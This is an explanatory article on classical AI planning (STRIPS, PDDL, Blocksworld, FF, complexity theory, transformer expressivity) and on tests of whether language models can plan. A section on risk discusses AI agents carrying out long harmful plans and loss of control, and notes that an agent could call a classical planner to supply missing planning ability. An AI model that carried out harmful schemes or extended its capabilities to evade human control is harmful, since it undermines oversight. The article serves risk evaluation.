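# Can language models plan? What classical planning research shows about the abilities and risks of AI agents

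## What a planning problem is and why planning ability matters for AI risk

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. In classical planning, its simplest and most studied form, the solver has a complete description of the starting situation, and each action has a single predictable outcome. The field goes back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. Researchers have since developed formal definitions, theorems about how hard planning problems are to solve, general-purpose solvers, and programs that check plans for errors. Since 2022 they have used this work to test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can plan. The results are relevant to the debate about AI risk because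 many scenarios that worry safety researchers involve an AI system carrying out a long plan without human direction.

Classical planning can describe very different activities. *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* (Helmert, 2006) lists elevator control, pumping petroleum products through pipelines, and solitaire card games. In the elevator example, the initial state is the elevator's location and the floors where passengers are waiting. The actions are moving the elevator and letting passengers on and off, and the goal is for each passenger to reach their destination floor. A single problem with its own initial state and goal is a planning task, and a family of tasks that share the same kinds of objects and actions is a domain.

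### States, actions and plans

The usual notation descends from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, give the definitions in a compact form. A state is a finite set of facts, such as "block A is on the table", and any fact outside the set counts as false. An action $a$ has three parts, each a set of facts: preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen; an add list of facts that it makes true; and a delete list of facts that it makes false. If the state $S$ contains all the preconditions, the action leads to

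$$Result(S, a) = (S \cup add(a)) \setminus del(a)$$

and if a precondition is missing, the result is undefined. A planning task is then a set of actions, an initial state $I$ and a set of goal facts $G$. A plan is a sequence of actions $P$ for which $G \subseteq Result(I, P)$. The goal need not describe the whole final state; anything it leaves out may end up either way.

Since 1998 researchers have written such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Here is the action of putting a block down on a table:

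```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob)
               (clear ?ob)
               (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

The variable `?ob` stands for any block. A robot arm can put a block down only if it is holding it. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, the arm is empty, and the arm no longer holds the block (the `not` line, which is the delete list). The description contains no advice about when to put a block down. Long and Fox's *The international planning competition series and empirical evaluation of AI planning systems* stresses this point because it makes the approach general. A classical planner takes any domain written this way and has to work out which of the possible actions are useful.

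### Sussman's three blocks

This action comes from Blocksworld, a domain in which the arm moves blocks one at a time onto the table or onto other blocks. The arm has four actions: pick up a clear block from the table, put down the block it is holding, unstack a clear block from another block, and stack the block it is holding onto a clear one.

A three-block task that Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s shows why planning takes more than ticking off goals. C starts on top of A, and B stands beside them on the table. The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, so that the blocks form a tower with A at the top. This plan works:

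| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A and B on the table |
| 1 | unstack C from A | arm holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | put down C | all three blocks on the table |
| 3 | pick up B | arm holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
| 5 | pick up A | arm holds A; B on C |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

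Prominent planners of the early 1970s handled subgoals one after the other. If such a planner starts with the subgoal of getting A onto B, it unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. That achieves the subgoal, but A must come off again before B can go onto C. In the lecture notes *BLOCKS WORLD*, the planner then unstacks A, puts it down, moves B onto C and stacks A on B again, for ten actions in all. Steps four and five cancel out (stacking A on B, then unstacking it), and without them so do steps three and six (picking up A, then putting it down). Removing these four steps leaves the plan in the table.

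Starting with B on C doesn't work either. The planner can do it immediately, in two actions, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower. To reach A, the planner must take B off C again. After eight actions, A is on B, but B is no longer on C. The six-action plan avoids both problems by interleaving the work on the two goals. It first clears A, which is part of getting A on B, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B.

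### How a planner finds the plan

The most direct method, forward search, starts from the initial state and generates every state that one action can reach, then every state one action beyond those, until some state contains the goal. In Sussman's task, only two actions are possible at the start, unstacking C and picking up B, and a computer can search every state immediately. But the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of blocks. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in almost 59 million. No known method for planning in general is efficient in the worst case.

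Practical planners therefore use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and explore states with low estimates first. One very influential way to estimate this distance is to ignore the delete lists, so that facts accumulate and are never removed. Once the arm is empty, it still counts as empty while it holds a block, and a clear block still counts as clear with another on top of it. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that an existing algorithm, Graphplan, solves this relaxed task in polynomial time. Their planner, FF (for Fast-Forward), uses the length of the relaxed plan as its estimate and computes it for every state the search reaches.

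At the start of Sussman's task, the relaxed plan has five actions: unstack C from A, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. The shortest real plan has six. The relaxed plan omits putting C down because the arm always counts as empty in the relaxed task. An earlier planner, HSP, used the same relaxation but added up the number of actions needed for each fact as if the facts were independent, so it counted shared actions twice. In Hoffmann and Nebel's example, two goals need the same preparatory step. HSP estimates that reaching both takes four actions, while the relaxed plan gives the correct number, three.

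The estimate can also mislead, as it does in Sussman's task. After the correct first move, unstacking C, the relaxed plan still has five actions. After the wrong one, picking up B, it has only four, because in the relaxed task C stays clear even with B on top of it. The real distance from there is seven. A planner that always chose the lower estimate would therefore pick up B first. FF uses a method that Hoffmann and Nebel call enforced hill-climbing, which searches breadth-first from the current state until it finds a state with a strictly better estimate, however many actions away that is. With B in the arm, it has to search four actions ahead (put B down, unstack C, put C down, pick up a block) before the estimate drops to three. Without FF's extra techniques for ordering goals, this search can return an eight-action plan that needlessly picks up B and puts it down again before the correct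 six actions.

Landmarks supply some of the missing information about order. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for the task. Every goal fact is trivially a landmark. In Sussman's task, so is "A is clear", since the arm cannot lift A otherwise. Deciding exactly whether a fact is a landmark is as hard as planning itself, but Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, showed how to find many landmarks quickly and how to order them. Roughly, one landmark should come before another if achieving them in the reverse order would force the planner to undo the one it achieved first and then restore it. In their stock example, B on C should come before A on B. By the same test, "A is clear" should come before B on C. The six-action plan follows this order, clearing A, then putting B on C, then A on B. Hoffmann and colleagues used ordered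 landmarks to break tasks into smaller pieces for existing planners. One of these, FF, ran faster, sometimes dramatically so, but usually produced slightly longer plans.

### Guarantees, validators and the competition

*A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* defines a planner as sound if every plan it returns leads from the initial state to the goal, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. The hill-climbing search in the planner FF is sound but incomplete, because it can enter a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Blocksworld has no dead ends, because every action there has an exact reverse. If hill-climbing fails, FF starts over with a complete search. A language model that writes out a plan is not guaranteed to be sound or complete.

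Soundness does not depend on a plan's length. In satisficing planning, any valid plan is acceptable, so the six-, eight- and ten-action solutions to Sussman's task all count. Optimal planning requires a plan with the fewest actions or the lowest total action cost, so only the six-action plan counts.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A validator applies the actions one at a time, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, and checks that the final state meets the goal. If a plan for Sussman's task began by picking up A, the validator would reject the first step because C is on A. The standard tool is VAL, which Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, describe as an outcome of the third International Planning Competition. Once the organisers had defined the planning language precisely, a program could decide whether a plan was valid. Validators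 are also useful for scoring language models. In an example from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a widely used test set, GPT-4 took six actions to solve a Blocksworld task that needs four. The validator accepted this plan, which a comparison with the reference answer would have marked wrong.

Drew McDermott organised the first International Planning Competition in 1998, with five planners and with PDDL as the common language. Later editions had separate optimal, satisficing (which rewards good plans) and agile (which rewards speed) tracks. The International Planning Competition (2026) has the same three tracks for tasks with numerical quantities. The simplest measure of a planner is coverage, the number of tasks it solves within fixed limits of time and memory. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) ran 29 planners from the competition's history on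 modern machines, giving each 30 minutes per task across 42 domains. FF, from 2000, solved 537 tasks. The 2011 version of LAMA, a planner that combines landmarks with FF's heuristic, solved 781, and the best of the 2023 entrants solved 953. Some old planners still beat the new ones on particular domains, though, and Long and Fox warn that success on existing benchmarks does not guarantee success on a new domain, which applies to any system tested this way.

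### From planning tests to estimates of risk

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model whose further training leads it to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result and chooses again, perhaps hundreds of times.

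Everyday planning tasks are a weak test of such systems, because a model that produces a sensible itinerary may have retrieved something similar from its training text instead of planning it. Blocksworld has the same problem, since it appears in many textbooks. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore added obfuscated versions of their domains, which replace the names of actions, facts and objects with misleading words or random strings. Putting a block down might become "succumb", for example. The logical structure stays the same, so the change makes no difference to a standard planner. If a model does much worse on the obfuscated version, its performance on the original depended partly on the names.

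Poor results on tests like these are not enough to show that language models acting autonomously pose little risk. One could argue that the risk is low because many of the most harmful things an AI system might do on its own would require long plans, and language models plan badly. But this argument also relies on unstated premises, and its premises need different kinds of evidence.

The view that serious harm would require long plans has fairly broad support. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a proposal by researchers from several AI companies, universities and institutes, lists long-horizon planning among nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. The 2026 International AI Safety Report names the ability to execute long-term plans among the conditions for loss of control, according to a summary on the law blog Inside Privacy,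 *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But some harms require no planning, such as when an agent wipes a database by mistake. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* explicitly sets aside the risks from models that perform important tasks incompetently, which poor planning may make worse.

Whether language models plan badly is an empirical question, and the answer depends on when they were tested. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench's first trials. Two years later, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) considered frontier models good enough to compare with the classical planner LAMA.

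The argument also assumes that the tests measure the kind of planning that harm would require. Shevlane and colleagues' description of long-horizon planning includes adapting to unexpected obstacles and to adversaries, neither of which a classical task contains. Real-world planning is harder in this respect, but it may be easier in others. A deployed agent can often see what happened and try again, while a model in a typical benchmark writes its whole plan without feedback. A benchmark score could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model would plan in deployment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that an improvement that looks modest on a general benchmark may be consequential in a particular operational setting.

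At first glance, the weakest assumption seems to be that an agent has only the planning ability of its own model. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user can supply a missing capability, or that a system can get it from other people or other AI systems. For planning, software that can do this already exists. An agent that can translate its situation into PDDL can use LAMA to search for a plan, and making that translation is a separate ability from solving Sussman's task unaided.

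A model that plans well is not necessarily dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from its propensity, meaning whether it would use that ability to do harm. People who find poor planning reassuring don't need to assume anything about propensity, because they treat inability as a barrier to harm whatever the model is disposed to do. Without that barrier, safety depends on the model's propensity and the safeguards around it.

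All of this depends on why a model fails a test. The model may be unable to reliably find plans of that kind, or the evaluation may be flawed, so that the same model would succeed under a fairer set-up. For example, a model might run out of permitted output before finishing a long answer. It might also give a correct plan in a format that the scoring program cannot parse; PlanBench marks an answer wrong if its extractor finds no plan in it. Some test sets might include tasks that have no solution.

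Failures are more likely to reflect a real limit on a model's planning ability if they persist when researchers vary the prompt and the answer format, allow ample output, and let the model try again with feedback from a validator. The evidence is stronger still if errors increase predictably with the number of steps or with conflicts between subgoals, or if researchers have proved that networks of a given design cannot do the necessary computation. Even then, the limit may apply only to one generation of models, as it does when a successor passes the same test.

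The best evidence that a failure is an artefact of the test is a change that makes the failure disappear without altering the planning task, such as a higher output limit or a corrected scoring program. Letting the model write a program that prints the moves gives more ambiguous evidence. Success may show that the model knew the method and only made mistakes when writing out hundreds of steps, but the computer also does part of the work. Obfuscation, which changes the names used in the problem, is ambiguous too. It leaves the search equally hard, so a lower score might mean that the model can no longer use remembered solutions or that it has trouble keeping track of misleading words. Telling these explanations apart requires further experiments, such as comparing misleading names with random ones or testing whether the model can still predict the effect of a single action after the names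 change.

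## How hard planning is for any solver

When a language model fails a planning test, the test may be too hard for any solver to pass. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require, and researchers have applied it to planning since the early 1990s. They found that planning in general is extremely hard, but that most of the domains commonly used as tests are much easier, at least when the plan doesn't have to be the shortest possible.

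### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. For satisficing planning, the question is whether a task has a plan, and for optimal planning, whether it has one within a given length or cost. The complexity of a question describes how quickly the work of answering it grows as the input gets longer.

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. Large sudoku puzzles are an example, since checking a completed grid is quick. A problem is in PSPACE if some algorithm solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. An algorithm that uses little memory can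 still run for a very long time, because it can overwrite the same memory repeatedly. For example, a counter with 50 binary digits fits in 50 memory cells but takes more than a quadrillion steps to run through all its values.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. The hardest problems in a class are called "complete" for it. A fast procedure can translate any problem in the class into any one of its complete problems, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would give one for every problem in PSPACE. Researchers widely assume the three classes are different, and most of the hardness results below depend on that assumption. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

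### Bylander's theorem

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. A propositional task has no variables, so it lists "put down A" and "put down B" as separate actions instead of using one general action for any block.

The proof has to show that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to answer the question. A task with $n$ facts has at most $2^n$ states, since each fact is either true or false. A plan that visits the same state twice contains a loop, and removing the loop leaves a shorter plan. So if there is any plan, there is one with fewer than $2^n$ actions. The algorithm doesn't need to store this plan, which may be far too long. To find out whether state $T$ is reachable from state $S$ within $N$ actions, it tries every state as a possible midpoint and checks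 whether $T$ can be reached through it, with at most $N/2$ actions for each half. It checks each half in the same way, halving the distance until only a single action is left. Starting from $2^n$, this takes $n$ halvings, and the algorithm has to store only a few states for each one, so it needs only polynomial memory, although it is far too slow to be practical.

The proof also has to show that planning is as hard as anything else in PSPACE. Bylander did this by turning computers into planning tasks. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A rule tells it what to do for each combination of internal state and symbol. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, a set of lecture slides, give a compact version of the translation.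 Some facts record the machine's internal state, some the position of the head, and some the symbol in each cell. Every rule then becomes one action for each cell where the machine might apply it:

```
Rule: in state q, reading 0: write 1, switch to state r, move right

Action for cell 7:
  preconditions:  state-q, head-at-7, cell-7-is-0
  add list:       state-r, head-at-8, cell-7-is-1
  delete list:    state-q, head-at-7, cell-7-is-0
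```

(If a rule leaves the symbol or the internal state unchanged, the action doesn't delete that fact.) The initial state describes the machine with its input on the tape, and the goal is for the machine to reach its accepting state. Each action carries out one step of the computation, so a plan exists if and only if the machine accepts its input. If the machine uses only a polynomial number of cells, the task has a polynomial number of facts and actions, and writing it down is quick. Anyone who could solve all planning tasks quickly could therefore quickly predict the outcome of any computation that fits in a polynomial amount of memory.

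This works even with simple actions. Bylander's version uses three small actions for each step, none with more than two preconditions and two effects. Later work reduced this to two preconditions and one effect. With one precondition and one effect, the problem is NP-hard, but its exact difficulty was still unknown when Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues examined small cases by computer in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026). They found that no such task with six facts has a shortest plan of more than 39 actions, although six facts allow 64 states.

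Delete lists cause much of the difficulty. If actions never make a fact false, every useful action adds at least one new fact, so no task with $n$ facts needs a plan longer than $n$ actions. Bylander showed that finding a plan then takes only polynomial time, provided that preconditions only require facts to be true, never false. FF's relaxed tasks meet both conditions.

### Plans of exponential length

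A binary counter shows how a short task description can require an enormous plan. Take $n$ facts, one for each digit, all false at the start, with the goal of making them all true. The action for a digit requires that digit to be false and all lower digits to be true. It makes the digit true and the lower ones false, which is how one adds 1 to a binary number. (The version of STRIPS in the previous section has no negative preconditions, but a second fact for each digit, "this digit is 0", does the same job.)

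With three digits, the only plan passes through 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 110 before it reaches 111, which takes seven actions. With $n$ digits, the plan has $2^n - 1$ actions, so thirty digits require more than a billion. Yet the solver never has to choose between actions, because only one is possible in each state.

The same is true of the tasks that the Turing machine translation produces. An ordinary machine has one rule for each situation, so at most one action is possible at each step. Planning is thus PSPACE-complete even when the solver never has to choose between actions. The solver could follow the actions one by one, but this might take exponentially many steps, and researchers don't expect any shortcut to work in every case.

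### Most benchmark domains are easier

Bylander's theorem covers every task that can be written in STRIPS, including tasks that encode Turing machines. Planning researchers mostly test their programs on a few dozen domains from the International Planning Competition. In *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, Helmert (2006) worked out how hard the domains from the third and fourth competitions are. The table shows some of these results, along with older ones for Blocksworld and Freecell.

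| Domain | Finding any plan | Finding a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| PSR (restoring power after a fault) | polynomial | polynomial |
| Depot, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite, Zenotravel | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Blocksworld | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Freecell | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Airport | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |

The five domains in the second row involve tasks such as delivering packages, flying passengers between cities and collecting samples with planetary rovers. In all of them, a planner can deal with one subgoal at a time, for example by flying each passenger to the right city separately. This wastes flights, and the hard part is working out which subgoals to handle together.

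Freecell is a solitaire card game. An ordinary deck has only finitely many deals, so researchers allow longer suits to study how the game's difficulty grows. Every solvable deal then has a solution of polynomial length, as Helmert showed in the doctoral thesis cited earlier, but deciding whether a deal is solvable is NP-complete.

In Airport, aircraft have to reach their runways and parking positions without getting too close to each other on the taxiways. The domain is PSPACE-complete, and some of its tasks have only exponentially long plans. Helmert also reports a proof that Airport remains PSPACE-complete when at most one action is possible at any time, as in the binary counter. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares, is also PSPACE-complete.

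A domain's complexity class describes its hardest tasks, and a test set may not contain any of them. In Promela, another competition domain, the planner must find a deadlock in a system of communicating processes. This is PSPACE-complete in general, but the competition used only two special cases, and Helmert proved that a planner can find optimal plans for both in polynomial time. In one, philosophers sit around a table and each needs two forks to eat. The shortest plan has two steps for each philosopher and leaves everyone holding one fork and waiting for another.

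Easy domains also help explain why heuristic planners do so well. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, studied 30 benchmark domains, assuming the planner had an ideal version of FF's heuristic, the length of the *shortest* plan that ignores delete lists. In 12 of the domains, FF's hill-climbing search would always find a plan in polynomial time. From any state where the search gets stuck, a better one is at most a fixed number of actions away, however large the task. The time needed to find a better state is exponential only in that distance, so it stays manageable.

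However, the ideal heuristic is NP-hard to compute, so FF uses an approximation. Hoffmann's experiments suggest that the approximation keeps many of the ideal heuristic's advantages in practice. The result shows that the 12 domains have a structure that a general-purpose planner can exploit, though it doesn't prove that FF is fast in all of them.

Using random tasks to avoid this issue can make the test too easy, according to Helmert. In one model of random tasks that Bylander studied, the vast majority can be solved by a trivial program that would be useless for any interesting application. The program gives up if some unmet goal isn't an effect of any action, and otherwise keeps applying actions that increase the number of goals achieved.

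### Blocksworld: easy to solve, hard to solve optimally

Blocksworld matters most here because so many tests of language models use it. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, describe a strategy that solves every solvable task by moving all the blocks onto the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, and each move takes two arm actions, so $n$ blocks need at most $4n$ actions, or 20 for five blocks.

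This strategy even gives the shortest plan for Sussman's three-block task. The task is famous for the conflict between its subgoals, but Gupta and Nau were surprised that this kind of conflict isn't what makes optimal planning in Blocksworld hard.

Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither block can go straight to its destination, because the other is in the way. One has to go on the table first, so the plan takes three moves instead of two. Here it makes no difference which one, but in larger tasks many deadlocks can overlap, and putting one block on the table may resolve several at once. In one of their examples, the most tempting choice resolves three deadlocks, but every plan that includes it has at least 16 moves, and the shortest plan has 15.

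Choosing the best set of blocks to put on the table is as hard as the NP-complete problem of removing the fewest connections from a network so that no loops remain. A good plan is still easy to find by moving a block to its final position whenever possible and otherwise putting some block on the table. The resulting plan is at most twice as long as the shortest possible plan, and it is optimal if there are no deadlocks.

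### Long plans can be easy and short plans hard

The Tower of Hanoi consists of three pegs and a stack of $n$ discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, all the others have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again, back on top of it. So each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ discs. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and twenty take more than a million.

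But a trivial rule determines every one of these moves. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disc to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three pegs. The direction depends on whether $n$ is odd or even. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. Anyone who knows the rule can produce the whole plan without searching, although a slip becomes more likely as the plan gets longer. This matters for the experiments on reasoning models in a later section.

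Freecell solutions, by contrast, are fairly short, but there is no known rule for choosing which card to move next, and a solver may have to explore a huge number of possibilities. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of how much planning ability a task requires.

Standard complexity classes don't separate these two sources of difficulty well. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, suggested measuring a solver's work against the permitted length of the plan as well as the length of the task description. A problem that permits a million-step plan then counts as large even if its description is short. Under this measure, STRIPS planning drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete, because checking a plan takes time in proportion to its length. The remaining difficulty is choosing the right actions.

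PSPACE-complete tasks don't always take longer to solve than NP-complete ones. In *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson describe two families of tasks, one in each category, that take roughly the same time. For many kinds of STRIPS task with $n$ facts, they proved that a solver needs about $2^n$ steps in the worst case, given a common assumption about a standard problem in logic. If that assumption holds, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more facts in the same time.

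### What this means for language models

Bylander notes that these results hold for planners of every type, and he applies the general point to living things and robots, since neither has time for intractable computations. Helmert likewise writes that "in the worst case, all planning algorithms are bad". The theorems apply to language models just as they apply to LAMA or to a person, because whatever a model does between reading a task and writing its answer is a computation.

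So the theorems can't show that language models have a special weakness in planning. To show that, researchers would need either a proof about the kind of network the models use or a comparison with other solvers on the same tasks.

The theorems also give little reason to think that AI agents couldn't carry out complicated harmful schemes. Planning is PSPACE-complete for companies and armies too, and they make complicated plans all the time. They usually need a plan that works, not the best possible one, and they rarely face problems as hard as those constructed to simulate a Turing machine. Uncertainty about the world doesn't change this conclusion much. Helmert and Röger list results showing that planning gets even harder in the worst case when actions have unpredictable outcomes or the solver can't see the whole situation, but that is also true for everyone.

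Complexity excuses some failures. We can't reasonably expect a model to find the shortest plan for hundreds of blocks with many deadlocks, or to solve every large Sokoban puzzle. No solver could write out the more than 18 quintillion moves needed to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs.

Computational hardness does not explain failures on small satisficing tasks. GPT-4 failed most of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench's first trials, even though any valid plan would have counted and it could have started by putting all the blocks on the table. Requiring an optimal plan doesn't explain failures either when the tasks are small enough. NP-hardness describes how the work grows with the number of blocks, and if the shortest plan has four actions, a computer can find it almost instantly by trying every possible sequence of actions.

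Obfuscated Blocksworld is slightly harder to judge. The table strategy still works, but a solver that doesn't recognise the domain has to work out a strategy from the action descriptions, and a fast method may be hard to find. The fairest comparison is with a classical planner that receives the same descriptions and has no special knowledge of Blocksworld. If the planner solves the tasks and the language model doesn't, the general difficulty of planning can't explain the model's failure.

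## What transformer networks can compute and learn about plans

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The design limits how many sequential steps a network can carry out before it produces each piece of output. This limit could in principle give language models a special weakness in planning, which the general complexity theorems can't show. It affects a model that answers immediately much more than one that writes out its reasoning first. A network may also fail to learn a method that it could carry out.

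### One pass through the network

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a second operation then transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, the network outputs one token.

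Each layer of the network processes all positions at the same time. A longer input adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers. A network with 50 layers does 50 rounds of work whether the task description has a hundred words or a hundred thousand.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes how researchers make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a set of connected logic gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The proof that transformers fall within TC⁰ replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Since the number of layers is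 fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth. The circuit needs majority gates because attention computes averages. The proof also assumes that the number of digits the transformer uses for each value grows only logarithmically with input length.

TC⁰ is part of P. Researchers believe it is much smaller, though nobody has proved that the two differ. If they are right, no transformer can solve certain fairly simple problems in one pass for inputs of every length. One is deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way connections. This is the most basic form of planning, with every state and action written out in full. A particular transformer might still answer correctly for every network up to some size.

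### What written steps add

When a model writes a chain of thought, each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model can store an intermediate result as text and continue from there, so the amount of sequential work grows with the number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. Their results, given standard assumptions about complexity classes, depend on how the number of written steps compares with the input length $n$:

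| Written steps | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about $\log n$ | only problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory, which still excludes the route problem |
| about $n$ | everything a finite-state machine can, and at most what takes roughly $n^2$ time |
| polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems in P |

To show that written steps are this powerful, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, with one token for each step of the machine. The token records the symbol the machine wrote and how its head moved. The network has no tape, so it must compute which symbol is now under the head. It adds up all the past movements to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote then. This construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified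 way of rescaling numbers between layers. The upper limits in the table don't depend on those modifications.

Finding some valid plan in Blocksworld takes only polynomial time, so a transformer that writes enough steps can find one for any number of blocks, for example by following Gupta and Nau's table strategy.

A transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can't solve every task in a PSPACE-complete domain such as Sokoban unless P equals PSPACE. The same limit applies to every polynomial-time program.

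Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a transformer that sees only a polynomially long window of its most recent text, but can write for as long as it needs, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. It keeps the contents of the simulated machine's tape in the window by repeatedly copying them forward. This is the same trade-off between memory and time as in Bylander's proof. By contrast, *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a model that keeps its whole history in a polynomially long context can decide only problems in P.

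### Learning to check plans

These results all concern what a transformer can express, that is, whether some setting of its internal numbers, or weights, would solve the problem. Training has to find such a setting from a finite set of examples. One test of whether it has found a general method is length generalisation, which means solving problems longer than those in the training data.

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du et al., 2026) studies length generalisation in plan verification. The network reads an initial state, a plan and a goal, and outputs a single token indicating whether the plan is correct.

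The analysis uses C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers learn easily. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare these counts. Earlier work proved that if a problem has a C-RASP program, an idealised training procedure produces a transformer that also works on inputs longer than those in training. In experiments, transformers tended to fail on longer inputs when the problem had no such program.

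To check a plan, the network has to track which facts are true at each point. It can do this by counting in domains that Sarrof and colleagues call well-formed, where every effect of an action changes something. An action adds a fact only when it is false and deletes it only when it is true, so additions and deletions of a fact alternate. The network can start with 1 if the fact is initially true or 0 if it is false, add the number of additions so far and subtract the number of deletions. The result is 1 if the fact is now true and 0 if it is false. Blocksworld is well-formed. For example, putting down a block makes it clear, which it never is while the robot is holding it.

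STRIPS in general allows actions with redundant effects. One of the test domains, Colors, involves putting coloured balls into bags and taking them out. In its unrestricted version, adding red to a bag that already contains red changes nothing. If a plan adds red to an empty bag twice and then removes it once, additions minus removals equals 1, but the bag contains no red. The network would instead have to find the last action that affected red, and no C-RASP program can do this for plans of every length.

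This obstacle concerns learning. Sarrof and colleagues cite a proof by Núñez-Molina and colleagues that a certain kind of transformer can express plan checking for all of STRIPS, at least with a fixed set of objects. Ordinary training isn't expected to find the weights that do this.

C-RASP also assumes a fixed vocabulary, but longer plans often involve more objects. The new version, C\*-RASP, adds an operation that tests whether two object names match. A program can use it to check that the ball a robot picks up in a room was there in the initial state, even if that ball's name never appeared in training. Sarrof and colleagues proved that every well-formed domain, and every domain without delete lists, has a C\*-RASP program that checks plans. Some unrestricted STRIPS domains have no such program.

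The guarantee of generalisation applies only above some unspecified length, and it assumes a procedure that selects the simplest network that is correct on all inputs up to half the target length. Real training does not follow this procedure exactly, so experiments are needed to check whether trained networks generalise. Sarrof and colleagues trained small networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200.

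The clearest contrast came from Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. In one version, the effect of a press depends on which lights are already on, so the network has to work out whether the number of past presses was odd or even. It did no better than chance on longer plans. In the well-formed version, each on/off combination of the affected lights has its own action, so pressing a corner light becomes eight different actions. The network generalised perfectly on this version. Networks also did well on the well-formed version of Colors, but their accuracy on the unrestricted version fell as plans got longer.

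Whether a transformer learns to check plans in a domain can therefore depend on how the domain is written. The negative result also doesn't cover many standard tests, because the official task generators produce only well-formed tasks for 70% of the domains in the 2023 planning competition's learning track. And it applies to networks that judge a plan immediately, whereas a model that wrote down the state after every action would only have to apply one action at a time.

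### Planning ahead without written steps

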